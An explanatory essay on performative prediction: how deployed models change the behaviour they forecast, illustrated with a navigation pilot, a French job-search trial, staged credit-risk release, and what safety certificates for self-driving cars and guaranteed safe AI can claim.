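Suppose a coin's probability of heads depends on the forecast. When the forecast probability of heads is θ, the true probability is ½ + 0.1θ + 0.2θ². The developers wrongly assume a straight line, ½ + βθ. With unlimited data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, they estimate β as 0.25 and conclude that the best forecast is 0.75.

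| Forecast | True chance of heads | Chance according to the fitted model | True squared error | Error according to the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 68.75% | 68.75% | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| 1.00 | 80% | 75% | 0.200 | 0.250 |

A response model can be accurate for the policy it recommends and wrong about the alternatives. When the developers publish 0.75, heads comes up exactly as often as they expected, which seems to confirm their model even though the best forecast is 1. They reject 1 because the model underestimates how strongly the coin would respond to it.

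A method that assumes a model of the response can still be useful because it needs much less data than one that assumes nothing about the response. Its statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as much data. For one method without a response model, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters. With five parameters, a tenfold reduction takes a million times as much data. In Lin and Zrnic's simulations, their method quickly approached the best result when the response model was correct, but levelled off at a worse result when the model was wrong.

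The remaining error can be too large for safety claims. Suppose the response model describes 95% of people correctly and the other 5% act arbitrarily. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound allows an excess loss of up to 0.2 from misspecification alone. The actual excess loss may be far smaller, but a bound of 0.2 cannot show that accidents happen less than once in a million trips. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar bound on the distance between the chosen model and the best one. That distance is zero if the true response is among those the developers considered, which is the assumption in doubt.

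Lin and Zrnic's method also needs data from several deployed models. Developers with data from only one have to estimate how strongly people will respond from theory or from studies of other populations. Even with measurements from the same population, the Nairobi researchers' model greatly overestimated how much gaming would worsen the standard rules' performance.

A developer could also build a response model by asking a language model to play thousands of borrowers with different incomes and habits, describing a new lending rule, and recording what each borrower does. Generating more borrowers would make the average more precise, but it would not correct any errors the language model makes about how borrowers behave. Matching past survey answers would be weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, since people may misreport their behaviour and the results may have been in the language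 model's training data. A better test would compare the simulated change in behaviour with the change real people made in response to a policy introduced after the language model was trained. The people who guessed how Kenyans would change their phone use did poorly on a similar test.

### What old data still support

Old data remain good evidence about mechanisms that do not respond to the model. A car's stopping distance on a wet road doesn't depend on what pedestrians expect the car to do. On the country road, the time a trip takes with a given number of cars doesn't depend on why the drivers chose that road. Engineers could measure this relation without a navigation display, although they would need evenings with about 600 cars or a similar road that is often busy. The drivers' choice of road does respond to the model. Developers who model travel times and road choice separately can use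 old data for travel times and look for other evidence about road choice.

Evidence from before deployment sometimes comes from similar past policies. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show how to use past surprises in interest rates to predict the effects of a new rule for setting them. Some surprises led to brief changes in rates and others to gradual ones. Economists can combine the measured effects of several surprises to imitate the path of rates that people would expect under the new rule.

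This avoids the Lucas critique under two assumptions. The economy must be approximately linear, so that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect. People must also care only about the expected path of interest rates, not about whether it comes from a rule or a surprise. The second assumption fails if, for example, people treat a rate change as a clue to what the central bank knows about the economy. McKay and Wolf could closely imitate several alternative rules with just two kinds of surprise, but they could not closely imitate a rule that kept the interest rate fixed. They consider the method less suitable for lasting changes, such as a new inflation target. In later conference slides, Wolf says the remaining role of economic models is to extrapolate from effects that researchers have already measured.

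New policies have no history of earlier use to learn from. Lucas thought economists could assess a tax credit that followed a stable rule known to everyone. But he doubted they could assess the credit that the United States introduced in 1962, because it was so new that it was hard to tell what firms expected of it. The first city to allow self-driving cars faces a similar problem. A later city could learn from the first one's experience if its drivers, its roads and the cars' behaviour are similar enough.

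## Measuring the response through experiments, pilots and staged release

The first city to allow self-driving cars cannot learn from other cities how its drivers will respond. Its best evidence will come from the deployment itself, if the deployment is designed so that its effects can be measured.

A randomised deployment gives the new policy to a randomly chosen group and keeps the old one for the rest. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then differ only in the policy, so the gap between their average outcomes estimates its effect. Randomisation creates the variation that old records usually lack. It also deals with drift, because a recession or a new housing estate affects both groups alike.

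### Steering clicks on a search page

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used this method to measure how far a search engine can steer its users. Its case study was an update to Google's search algorithm that moved rival price-comparison services down the page and showed Google's own service in eye-catching boxes. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion over these changes in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

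The researchers could not change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results on the user's screen. For each search, it picked an arrangement at random, such as the usual order or one with the first two results swapped. More than 80 people used it for their everyday searches over five months, which gave data on about 57,000 searches.

When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, that result got 42% fewer clicks on average. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages where adverts or shopping boxes naturally appear, a lower position combined with these elements cut its clicks by 66%. The effect of position was larger on Bing, but less certain because participants seldom used Bing.

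Performative power is a measure of this ability to steer people. Let z₀ be a user's outcome under the platform's current design and zₐ the outcome under an alternative design a. Then

PP = max over a of the average of E|zₐ − z₀|,

where the average runs over all users and the maximum over a chosen set of designs the platform could adopt. Suppose that z is 1 when a user clicks the first result and 0 otherwise, and that this result normally gets 50 clicks per 100 searches. A 42% fall leaves 29 clicks, so the platform's performative power is at least 0.21. It could be higher, because the researchers tried only a few mild rearrangements. *Performative Power* (2022) derived a bound of the same kind from an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an advert in the first slot instead of the second was worth 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the usual rate in the second slot.

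A competition authority can use a lower bound on the response to show that a platform has power. Someone licensing an AI's actions needs an upper bound, which an experiment that tries a few designs cannot provide without further assumptions.

The browser experiment also missed the responses that a permanent change would cause. Only about 80 people saw the altered pages, so the owners of demoted websites had no reason to rewrite their pages or buy adverts. The order changed at random from one search to the next, so users had little chance to learn that the first result had become less useful. The design still works well for measuring the immediate effect on clicks, because one user's click hardly affects what another user does.

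### A pilot that gets the sign wrong

Drivers do affect one another. Suppose the navigation company tests its display on the concert traffic by showing the 15-minute forecast to 100 of the 1,000 drivers, chosen at random. As before, 60% of the drivers who see the forecast take the country road, and 10% of the others do. The country road then carries 60 + 90 = 150 cars, and the trip on it takes 17.5 minutes. If the main road still takes 30 minutes, the results are as follows.

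| Drivers shown the forecast | Country road trip | Average trip, drivers with the forecast | Average trip, drivers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 min | – | 28.5 min |
| 100 | 17.5 min | 22.5 min | 28.8 min |
| All 1,000 | 40 min | 36 min | – |

In the pilot, the forecast is nearly right and saves its users more than six minutes. When everyone sees it, the average trip takes 7.5 minutes longer than it did with no display. The main road would speed up once 500 cars had left it, but its travel time would have to drop to about 11 minutes for the average trip to be as short as it was with no display.

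Although the company randomised correctly, a simple comparison of the two groups assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the treatment. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. Here, interference slightly slows the comparison group, whose trips take 28.8 minutes instead of 28.5. The more serious error is to assume that 1,000 drivers would each gain as much as each of the 100 did.

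A better design also varies the share of people who get the treatment. If the company showed the forecast to none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the drivers on different evenings, the country road would take 15, 21, 28, 34 and 40 minutes respectively. The company could then detect the harm well before showing the forecast to every driver.

### Who loses when some job seekers get help

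Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design on a French programme for graduates who had been out of work for six months or more. The government paid private agencies to find them jobs. Each participant was supposed to meet an assigned caseworker every week. An agency could earn €1,600 to €2,100 per person, with a quarter paid on enrolment, 40% when the person signed a contract for a lasting job, and the rest if they still had a job six months later.

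The programme may have helped some people at the expense of others. It involved no predictive model, but an AI deployed across a market could have the same effect. Suppose two graduates want the same vacancy, and a caseworker helps one of them get it while the other is in the comparison group. A standard trial would record a success for the programme and a failure for the comparison group, although the number of jobs has not changed.

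For each of 235 local labour markets, the researchers randomly set the share of eligible job seekers who would be offered the programme at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each market would get an offer. About a third of those offered the programme enrolled. Eight months later, a government survey asked whether people had found work. The main analysis covers the 11,806 who had not reported having a job at the start. The table shows the estimated differences in percentage points.

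| Comparison | Fixed-term contract of six months or more | Any stable job |
|---|---|---|
| People offered help, against others in the same markets | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| People not offered help, against people in markets without the programme | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| People offered help, against people in markets without the programme | +1.0 | +0.4 |

A trial that compared only people within the same markets would have found a 2.5-point gain in stable jobs. The gain was 0.4 points when measured against markets the programme never entered, and most of the apparent benefit came from the comparison group doing worse. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost.

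The evidence for displacement is suggestive but not firm, because the 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level and the 1.3-point loss is not significant. Displacement was clearer among men than among women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. It was also stronger in weak labour markets and in occupations where graduates competed mainly with other graduates. These last two patterns fit a theory in which employers do not create enough new vacancies to absorb the extra job searching.

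If displacement caused the losses, they should have grown with the share of people offered help, but the data could not show whether they did. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share of them offered help from 25% to 75% raised the proportion of all young job seekers with an offer by 9.5 points. Only about a third enrolled, so the proportion who got help rose by about 3 points. Even with 235 markets and thousands of people, the experiment had too little variation to estimate how losses change with the share offered help, which a developer would need to know.

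In July 2008 the government offered the agencies a more profitable contract for similar work. Many seem to have responded by all but abandoning the experiment, and some people from the comparison group began to enter the new scheme. So the researchers left the last three monthly groups of job seekers out of their analysis.

This design needs many markets that have little effect on one another. France has hundreds of local labour markets, but the portfolio insurers of 1987 all sold into the same American stock market, with no second one for comparison. Developers can vary how much an AI trades in a single national market from week to week, but the weeks are not independent if prices and habits carry over from one to the next.

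### When the pilot and the population respond differently

A developer who has run a pilot still has to generalise from its participants to everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how badly this generalisation can fail when both groups respond to the model's predictions. In one example, a navigation company tests a model in San Francisco before releasing it across the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, drivers in San Francisco trust the forecasts and make them come true, while drivers elsewhere react in the opposite way and make them false. Retraining on data from the pilot then improves the model's accuracy for the pilot drivers but reduces it for everyone else.

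The theory turns this worst case into a bound. Let Risk(θ, D) again be the expected loss of model θ on data from D. The gap between the population's error and the pilot's error is at most

highest Risk(θ, D) for any D within b of the population − lowest Risk(θ, D) for any D within b′ of the pilot data,

where b and b′ limit how far the response can move each set of data. The limits depend on how many people respond. If m of the n people in the pilot change, the theory takes m/n as an estimate of the share who will change in the population and adds an allowance for sampling error.

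A larger pilot reduces the sampling error, but the part of the bound that comes from the response shrinks only if a smaller share of people respond. Rodemann and colleagues call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. If a job centre uses its model to help more clients, its records become a less reliable guide to clients elsewhere.

This trade-off applies to a developer who knows how many people responded but not how they responded. A randomised pilot with a comparison group does better because the comparison group shows what happens without the model, and treating more people can make the estimated effect more precise. The worst case also requires the two groups to react in opposite ways, which is unlikely if the people in the pilot are chosen at random and each responds independently.

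Because of interference, a pilot can nearly confirm a forecast that fails at full release. When 100 drivers saw the forecast, the trip took 17.5 minutes, close to the forecast time, but when everyone saw it, the trip took 40 minutes. The bound does not fully cover such cases, because it assumes that the same share of people will respond in the population as in the pilot. In a bank run, the share of depositors who withdraw depends on how many others do. The theory also assumes that the original sample is drawn at random from the population, which would not hold for a pilot confined to San Francisco.

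### A bound worked out for German job seekers

Rodemann and colleagues illustrated their bounds with German employment records. They imagined a job centre that predicts who will stay unemployed and sends the people at highest risk on training courses. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days, a response rate of 3%. The researchers then bounded how much larger the retrained model's error could be on the original population than on its own training data. With 95% confidence, the gap is at most 0.30. Sampling accounts for 0.02 of this bound and the response for 0.29 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

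The bound is in nats, the unit of the loss used to train the model. Forecasting 50% for everyone always gives a loss of 0.69 nats. If the model's training loss were 0.45, the bound would allow a true loss of 0.75, which is worse. Only a model with a training loss below about 0.39 would be certain to beat the 50% forecast. The actual models were weak, with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

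The figure of 0.30 also applies only to the population before anyone there has responded, so it does not bound the error after a national release. The records contained no real predictions, and the 1,816 people include everyone whose data changed for any reason. The calculation sets the sensitivity ε to 0.03 because 3% of people changed, but sensitivity measures how far the data move when the model changes, which nobody observed. The calculation also seems to contain an arithmetic error, since the formula and inputs in the appendix give about 0.42 for the response instead of 0.29. Rodemann and colleagues present the example only as an illustration of the bounds.

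A second exercise covered a response by the whole population, but the researchers simulated that response. They took 41,585 job seekers, assigned between 1% and 50% of them to training, and assumed that training always led to a job. The response adds 56√ξ nats to the bound, where ξ is the share of people who get training. This is 5.6 nats at 1% and about 40 nats at 50%. Under the paper's limits on the model, the model's loss can never exceed about 5.3 nats, so the bound is uninformative even at 1%.

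The bounds are loose because they assume little about how people respond, so they are useful more for the advice that follows from them. A developer who knows nothing about the response gets the strongest guarantee by releasing the model fitted before anyone had responded, and using the later rounds of the pilot only to estimate how many people will respond. A retrained model may still be much more accurate in practice if the population responds as the pilot did.

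### Relaxing a limit one step at a time

In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) release a very cautious version of the system to everyone and relax it in stages, instead of releasing it to only some people. Their main example is a bank whose model scores each applicant's risk of default. The bank automatically approves everyone whose score is below a cut-off u, and its staff review the rest. At u = 0 it approves nobody automatically. The loss is the share of all applicants who are automatically approved and then default, and the aim is to keep it below a limit α at every stage.

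After each stage, the bank collects new data and raises the cut-off from u to the highest u′ for which

measured loss at u′ + c + τ(u′ − u) ≤ α.

The bank calculates the measured loss by applying the new cut-off to the latest applicants, who were responding to the old one. The term c allows for sampling error, and τ(u′ − u) is a margin for the response to the change in the cut-off. If the response can change the loss by at most γ per unit of change in the cut-off, the true loss after the change is at most the measured loss plus c plus γ(u′ − u). This bound stays within the limit as long as τ is at least γ.

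For example, suppose the limit is 5%, the sampling allowance is 1 percentage point and τ is 0.1, so raising the cut-off by 10 points requires a margin of 1 point. In the first data, each 10-point increase in the cut-off adds 1 point to the measured loss, so the bank can raise the cut-off from 0 to 20%.

Applicants then learn what lowers their scores, and some lower them without becoming more likely to repay. In the next data, the loss at a cut-off of 20% is 3%, up from 2%. Each further 10 points on the cut-off still adds 1 percentage point to the loss, so the bank can raise the cut-off only to 25%.

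| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Old cut-off | 0% | 20% |
| New cut-off | 20% | 25% |
| Measured loss at the new cut-off | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Sampling allowance | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Margin for the response | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Total | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Without the margin, the bank would have gone straight to a cut-off of 40%, where the first data showed a loss of 4%. If the response had grown in proportion, it would have added 2 percentage points, making the true loss 6%.

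The process stops when a step is no larger than (Δα − 2c)/(2τ), where Δα is how far below the limit the bank is willing to finish. If Δα is 3 points, the bank stops after any step of 5 points or less, so it would stay at 25%. Because the process continues only after steps of more than 5 points, it needs at most 20 rounds, and the sampling allowance has to hold in all of them. By the paper's simplest formula, an allowance of 1 point with 90% confidence overall requires about 30,000 applicants per round.

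Every applicant faces the same cut-off at each stage, so the data include any effect that applicants have on one another at that setting. A pilot limited to a tenth of the applicants could miss such effects. But the bank has no comparison group, so it cannot tell losses caused by applicants' response to the cut-off from losses caused by a recession. The measured loss includes both, which is enough to judge the current setting, but the margin does not cover a recession that begins after the last measurement.

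### What the credit simulation tested

Li and colleagues tested the method on real records of borrowers, some of whom had fallen seriously behind on their payments. Like Perdomo and colleagues, they simulated how people responded. Any applicant who could get below the cut-off by lowering their score by 0.3 did so, without changing their actual chance of falling behind. The bank saw 2,000 applicants per round. The limit was 30%, which is high because the researchers had selected roughly equal numbers of good and bad borrowers.

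Because the researchers had written the rule for the response, they could calculate that γ was at most 1.38. The loss stayed within the limit when τ was at least 1.38, as the theorem guarantees, and also when τ was only 0.5. The researchers suggest that the true γ may have been between 0.2 and 0.5, which would make the calculated bound roughly three to seven times too high. A larger τ means smaller steps, and therefore more rounds.

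A second test used the original data, in which 6.4% of borrowers fell behind, and controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses instead of the overall average. The limit on γ dropped to about 0.2 because fewer borrowers in these data fell behind. But the method required τ to be ten times γ, since a response concentrated among the worst tenth of cases has ten times the effect on their average. Under the same formula, controlling the average of the worst 0.1% would require a factor of 1,000. A developer who cares most about rare disasters would therefore have to move very slowly or show that the response is extremely weak.

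### Where staged release can fail

The guarantee depends on γ, which a real bank does not know. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the likely size of γ from knowledge of the field and choosing a τ larger than that estimate. The worked example used τ = 0.1. If the true γ had been 0.2, the first step would have produced a loss of 2 + 4 = 6%, and the bank would have learned this only from the defaults.

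Each completed step provides some evidence about γ. In the example, raising the cut-off by 20 points added 1 point to the loss through the response, which suggests a γ of about 0.05. But the next step may set off a much stronger response, as when the country road suddenly empties once the forecast reaches 50%. People who mean to exploit a system also have a reason to wait, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did for several months. A lender that raised its limits because of those quiet months would have increased the amount the fraudster could steal.

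The safest setting may also reveal no outcomes. The simulation used a dataset that recorded how every borrower behaved, but a real bank with no automatic approvals learns only about the applicants its staff approve. If the staff reject those who look unreliable, the rest will default less often than the full group would have, and the measured loss will be too low. The problem is worse when the safest setting is to switch the system off. A self-driving car that stays in the garage causes no collisions, but its developers get no data about how other drivers respond to it.

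The bank could learn more by approving a few applicants at random, including some its staff would have rejected. It would lose money on some of them, but the amount could be small and known in advance. The equivalent for self-driving cars is to put a few on the road before the data can justify it. Safety drivers can limit the danger, but each time one takes over, developers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

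The method can fail when responses are slow, even if τ is large enough. The margin covers only the latest step, because the method assumes that the response to earlier steps is already in the data. Suppose each 10-point increase in the bank's cut-off eventually adds exactly 1 point to the loss through the response, which is what the margin allows. But applicants take a year to adapt, and the bank measures the loss after a month.

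The bank raises the cut-off to 20%, as before. A month later the measured loss at that cut-off is still 2%, so the rule permits a cut-off of 30%, with a measured loss of 3%, a sampling allowance of 1 point and a margin of 1 point. The next month the rule permits 35%, and the process stops. The bank has passed every check, but once applicants adapt, the loss will be 3.5 + 3.5 = 7%.

To prevent this, the bank could keep a margin for every step whose response might be incomplete. It would then have to stay at 20% until the year was over. This would make the release much slower and require the bank to know how long people take to adapt. A bank releasing its first such system has no record to learn this from.

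The French job-search programme shows that the timing of a measurement can matter. Eight months after the offer, people who received it were more likely to have a stable job than those who did not. The researchers surveyed them again after 12, 16 and 20 months, and the version of the study published in 2013 reports that the gains were temporary. A government that used the eight-month survey to decide whether to expand the programme would have expanded it for a benefit that did not last.

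## What a safety certificate can claim when people respond to the system

A safety certificate is a proof or bound showing that an AI meets a safety requirement, relative to a stated world model, so its value depends on the model's assumptions about people. Developers who have run a pilot or staged release know how people responded at the scale they reached, until they stopped measuring, but the certificate has to cover what happens afterward.

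### Guaranteed safe AI

The most detailed proposal for such certificates is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It combines the world model with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which checks the AI against the specification within the model and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. The certificate may prove that a violation is impossible in the model or put an upper limit on its probability.

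The definition also requires the world model to cover every potential effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution if feasible. These effects include people's responses to the system. If a self-driving car's certificate ignores how drivers adapt to the car, it does not meet the definition, even if the proof is sound.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no explicit model) to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A black-box simulator trained on data is level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are level 3. One system can combine models from different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of society. But a proof about a car's brakes does little to show that the car is safe if the safety argument also assumes that the driver behind will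 keep a safe distance.

The authors acknowledge that people will respond to the system. They argue against relying on tests alone, partly because a million safe test miles may mean little once drivers become more aggressive. They add in a footnote that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that the data will shift. But a world model fitted to the same million miles has the same gap, so replacing the test with a model helps only if the model includes something about how people adapt that the miles did not contain. Using a model does at least force developers to write down their assumption about adaptation, so critics can challenge it.

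### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing possible behaviours for each person instead. The verifier must then show that the AI meets the specification whichever of these behaviours occurs, so nobody needs to know how likely each one is.

For example, suppose a self-driving car needs four seconds to cross a junction, and another driver is approaching. The "gap" is the time the driver would take to reach the junction at their current speed. The car may cross only if it will be clear before the driver arrives. For simplicity, we assume drivers change speed instantly.

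| Behaviours in the set | Smallest gap in which the car may cross |
|---|---|
| Driver halves speed | 2 seconds |
| Driver halves speed or keeps it | 4 seconds |
| Driver may also speed up by a quarter | 5 seconds |
| Driver may also double speed | 8 seconds |
| Driver may do anything | None |

Suppose no driver in the recordings sped up. As a margin, the developers allow for drivers going a quarter faster, and the verifier accepts gaps of five seconds. A year later, some drivers have learned that the car gives way to anyone who accelerates, and they speed up by half. A driver who was five seconds away now arrives in 3.3 seconds, while the car is still in the junction. The verifier made no mistake, but the set of behaviours it checked left out one that drivers had learned from the car's own policy.

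A wider set of possible responses can instead make the car too cautious. If the developers allow for drivers doubling their speed, and rush-hour gaps rarely exceed six seconds, the car will hardly ever cross. If a driver may do anything, the verifier cannot certify even standing still as safe, because someone could swerve into the stopped car. Developers who use sets don't need probabilities, but they still need evidence about the limits of people's responses.

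The method works best when even the worst response is tolerable. After the concert, the trip on the country road takes 10 minutes if nobody else uses it and 60 if all 1,000 cars do, so the modellers could certify that range without knowing what the drivers would choose. The range includes the actual time of 40 minutes, although no past evening had come close to that time. This would satisfy an official who needs the trip to take no more than an hour, but it would not help a driver choose between that road and a 30-minute alternative.

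Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, defends such models in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* as sound overapproximations, meaning that everything they imply is true, even if imprecise. One example is a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Another is a test of each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to check that the virus cannot infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it could be reliable because human proteins do not change in response to it. A commenter on Ammann's article asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which is a harder problem.

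Ammann concedes that the approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes the total predictable. The uses Ammann considers promising include power grids and supply chains. However, the law of large numbers smooths out differences between people only if they act more or less independently. If 1,000 drivers each have a 10% chance of taking the country road, the number who take it will almost always be between 70 and 130. If a forecast shown to all of them raises that chance to 60%, averaging does not remove the change. Suppliers could likewise shift together if they all learned how a purchasing AI chooses between bids.

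A compromise is to limit how common a behaviour can be without giving its exact rate. A model might assume that at most one approaching driver in 1,000 speeds up by more than a quarter. This permits more than a set containing every behaviour does, but the one-in-1,000 limit is a claim about how drivers respond, so it needs its own evidence.

### An error rate that depends on the policy

Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a simple formula for the risk that the world model is wrong. Suppose a policy provably meets the specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

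(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The difficulty is knowing ε, the chance of an error at each step. If ε is 0.0001, the chance of no error in 100 steps is 99%. This figure hardly depends on whether the errors are independent, because the chance of any error in n steps is never more than nε, which is 1% here.

Developers can estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with what happened under the old policy. A new policy may have a different ε, because it may take the car into situations where the model is less accurate, and because people may respond to it. If ε₀ is the model's error rate for the new policy when people still behave as they did before, and ε_R is the increase caused by their response, then

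ε = ε₀ + ε_R.

Data from before deployment can help estimate ε₀ if they cover the situations the new policy will reach. Collecting more of these data does not reduce the uncertainty about ε_R. If people's response raised ε from 0.0001 to 0.002, the guarantee over 100 steps would fall from 99% to 82%.

Strict requirements make even ε₀ hard to establish. With 50 junctions per trip, keeping failures below one per million trips requires an ε of about 0.00000002 under the formula. Showing this by direct testing with 95% confidence would take about 150 million crossings without a model error. All of these crossings would have to happen before people responded to the new policy, so the result would still leave out ε_R.

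People's response to the system may also make the model wrong at every step at once. Suppose the model fails at every junction if drivers have learned to exploit the car, and otherwise makes no errors. If there is a 10% chance that drivers have learned to do this, the chance of a trip without a model error is 90%, whether the trip has one junction or 50. Shortening the period that a certificate covers reduces the risk from errors that build up over time, but it does not reduce this risk.

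### What engineering standards ask for

Engineers already have standards for deciding how far to trust a simulation. Under NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), modellers validate a simulation by comparing its results with a referent, which can be data from the real system, a similar system or a more detailed model. The domain of validation is the range of inputs for which the results and the referent agree well.

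NASA grades the evidence from 0 to 4. Level 1 requires a sound concept that addresses the stated problem. Level 2 requires the model to agree with measurements from a representative system on at least some important results. Level 4 requires the model to agree on all results with measurements from the real system in its operating environment, at test points that span everything the system will do. A more detailed model that meets the same conditions can replace the measurements.

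Each proposed use gets its own grade. A model gets a 4 only if the use is within the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses, and at most a 1 if the use differs greatly from all earlier ones.

With these rules, the modellers would have caught the error in the concert forecast if they had treated the number of cars as an input. Their domain of validation ended at around 100 cars, and the forecast was for 600. The rules help less with the drivers who learn to speed up, because the gap, the speed and the junction layout may all lie within the domain of validation while the drivers' experience of the car, which is not an input, has changed. Direct measurements also cannot reach level 4 before deployment, because the operating environment includes people who have adapted to a policy that nobody has used yet.

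NASA also expects modellers to renew their records whenever the real system or the model changes. For a heat shield, such changes are occasional and have nothing to do with the simulation. In a market or on a road, using the model may change the system, so relying on the records can make them out of date.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices. ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation* describes the standard's 13 credibility factors, which cover verification, validation and how well the model applies to its context of use. The standard requires more rigour when the device is riskier and when more of the design depends on the simulation. Validation compares the simulation with physical tests, such as those on a laboratory bench or in animals. Simulating a heart valve doesn't change how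 it behaves on a bench, but a good simulation might persuade doctors to implant the valve in sicker patients.

*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for computational modeling and simulation* (Pilch, Oberkampf and Trucano, 2007) presents a scheme from Sandia National Laboratories for judging predictions made by solving partial differential equations numerically. Assessors give a score from 0 to 3 to each of six elements, including the physics, the numerical accuracy and the validation. By design, the scores do not show whether the predictions are good enough for a given purpose. The scheme suits problems such as heat flowing through a metal plate, where publishing the solution does not change the flow.

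All three documents address systems that mostly do not react to the model. Bank supervisors assumed the same of markets when they approved risk models by comparing them with a year of past results.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposes that whoever deploys a system should validate its learned environment for the intended use before trusting it. Deployers would have to say where the model stops being reliable and who can halt the deployment. Zou (2026) distinguishes prediction from assurance in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know what will happen to the car if visibility gets worse. Similarly, the engineer needs to know how drivers will respond if the car's policy changes, which data recorded under one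 policy may not show.

### What a defensible certificate would contain

A worked example shows what a certificate has to include. Suppose a developer wants to certify that at most 1% of trips will involve an incident such as a forced emergency stop. Each trip crosses 50 junctions. The verifier proves that the rate in the world model is at most 0.2%, and testing supports an ε₀ of at most 0.00005. An incident happens either because the model allowed for it or because the model was wrong somewhere on the trip, so

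incident rate ≤ 0.2% + 50 × (0.00005 + ε_R) = 0.45% + 50 × ε_R.

The total stays within 1% as long as ε_R is no more than 0.00011. The claim must include this condition along with the 1% bound, so the certificate might contain the following entries.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy | One version of the driving software, which crosses only in gaps of at least five seconds |
| Scale | Up to 200 cars in one city, with no other operator |
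| Assumed limit on the response | ε_R of at most 0.00011 |
| Evidence for the limit | A six-month pilot with different numbers of cars in different districts |
| Expiry | After five months, or sooner if the policy or scale changes or monitoring raises an alarm |
| Monitoring | The share of approaching drivers who speed up |

The scale of deployment matters because a limit that holds for a small one may fail for a large one. In the navigation company's pilot, the trip on the country road would have taken only 19.5 minutes even if all 100 drivers who saw the forecast had followed it. Showing the forecast to everyone raises the longest possible trip to 60 minutes. The entry also has to mention other operators, since drivers may learn from one company's cars how to treat another's.

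Developers should present the evidence for the limit separately from the evidence for the rest of the model. Otherwise, a long test record that supports only ε₀ can make the whole certificate look well founded. If the limit rests on judgement, developers should say so and show what happens if that judgement is wrong. In the example, doubling ε_R to 0.00022 would raise the bound on the incident rate from 1% to 1.55%.

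The expiry date depends on how fast the response can grow. Suppose we estimate from the pilot that ε_R starts at zero and rises by at most 0.00002 a month as drivers get used to the cars. It could reach the limit after five and a half months, so the certificate should expire before that. If doubling the number of cars made drivers adapt twice as fast, the certificate should expire in less than three months.

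Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They propose this to make guarantees more reliable and verification easier. When people respond to the system, each renewal can also use data from people who have experienced the current policy. The developer can then measure some of the response it previously had to assume, although people's habits may still be changing.

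### What monitoring can catch

Incidents on 1% of trips would show up quickly in the records, but serious injuries might not. At one serious injury per million trips, a fleet making 10,000 trips a week would have one about every two years. Several people might be hurt before the developer noticed that the rate had doubled, so it is better to watch for behaviour that comes before injuries.

If the world model fails in about one in ten cases in which an approaching driver speeds up, the limit of 0.00011 corresponds to about one driver in 900 speeding up. Staff who review 9,000 recorded encounters a week should then expect about 10 such drivers at the limit and 20 at twice the limit. An alarm set at 18 drivers would sound in 1.4% of weeks when the rate was at the limit, but it would miss a doubled rate in about 30% of weeks. Detecting a doubled rate could therefore take more than a week, and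 the certificate's expiry date should allow for that delay.

The monitor also has to track the harm itself, because a self-fulfilling forecast, like the newspaper's 90% chance of a bank run, looks accurate. Where possible, the developer should compare the harm in places that use the AI with the harm in places that don't.

If a safety certificate holds only under certain conditions, monitoring is how anyone finds out that a condition has failed. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called anomaly detection an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair objection to an unconditional guarantee, but it has less force against a conditional one. Martinez Suñe makes a related point in reply to another critic, arguing that the approach aims for a quantified risk rather than a failure rate of zero.

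When a monitor raises an alarm, a safer controller has to take over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The advanced controller stays in charge only while the cautious one could still bring the system back to safety, so the verifier may need to check just two steps ahead. This is a sensible way to get a strong guarantee from a short proof when the proof is about a car's position and speed.

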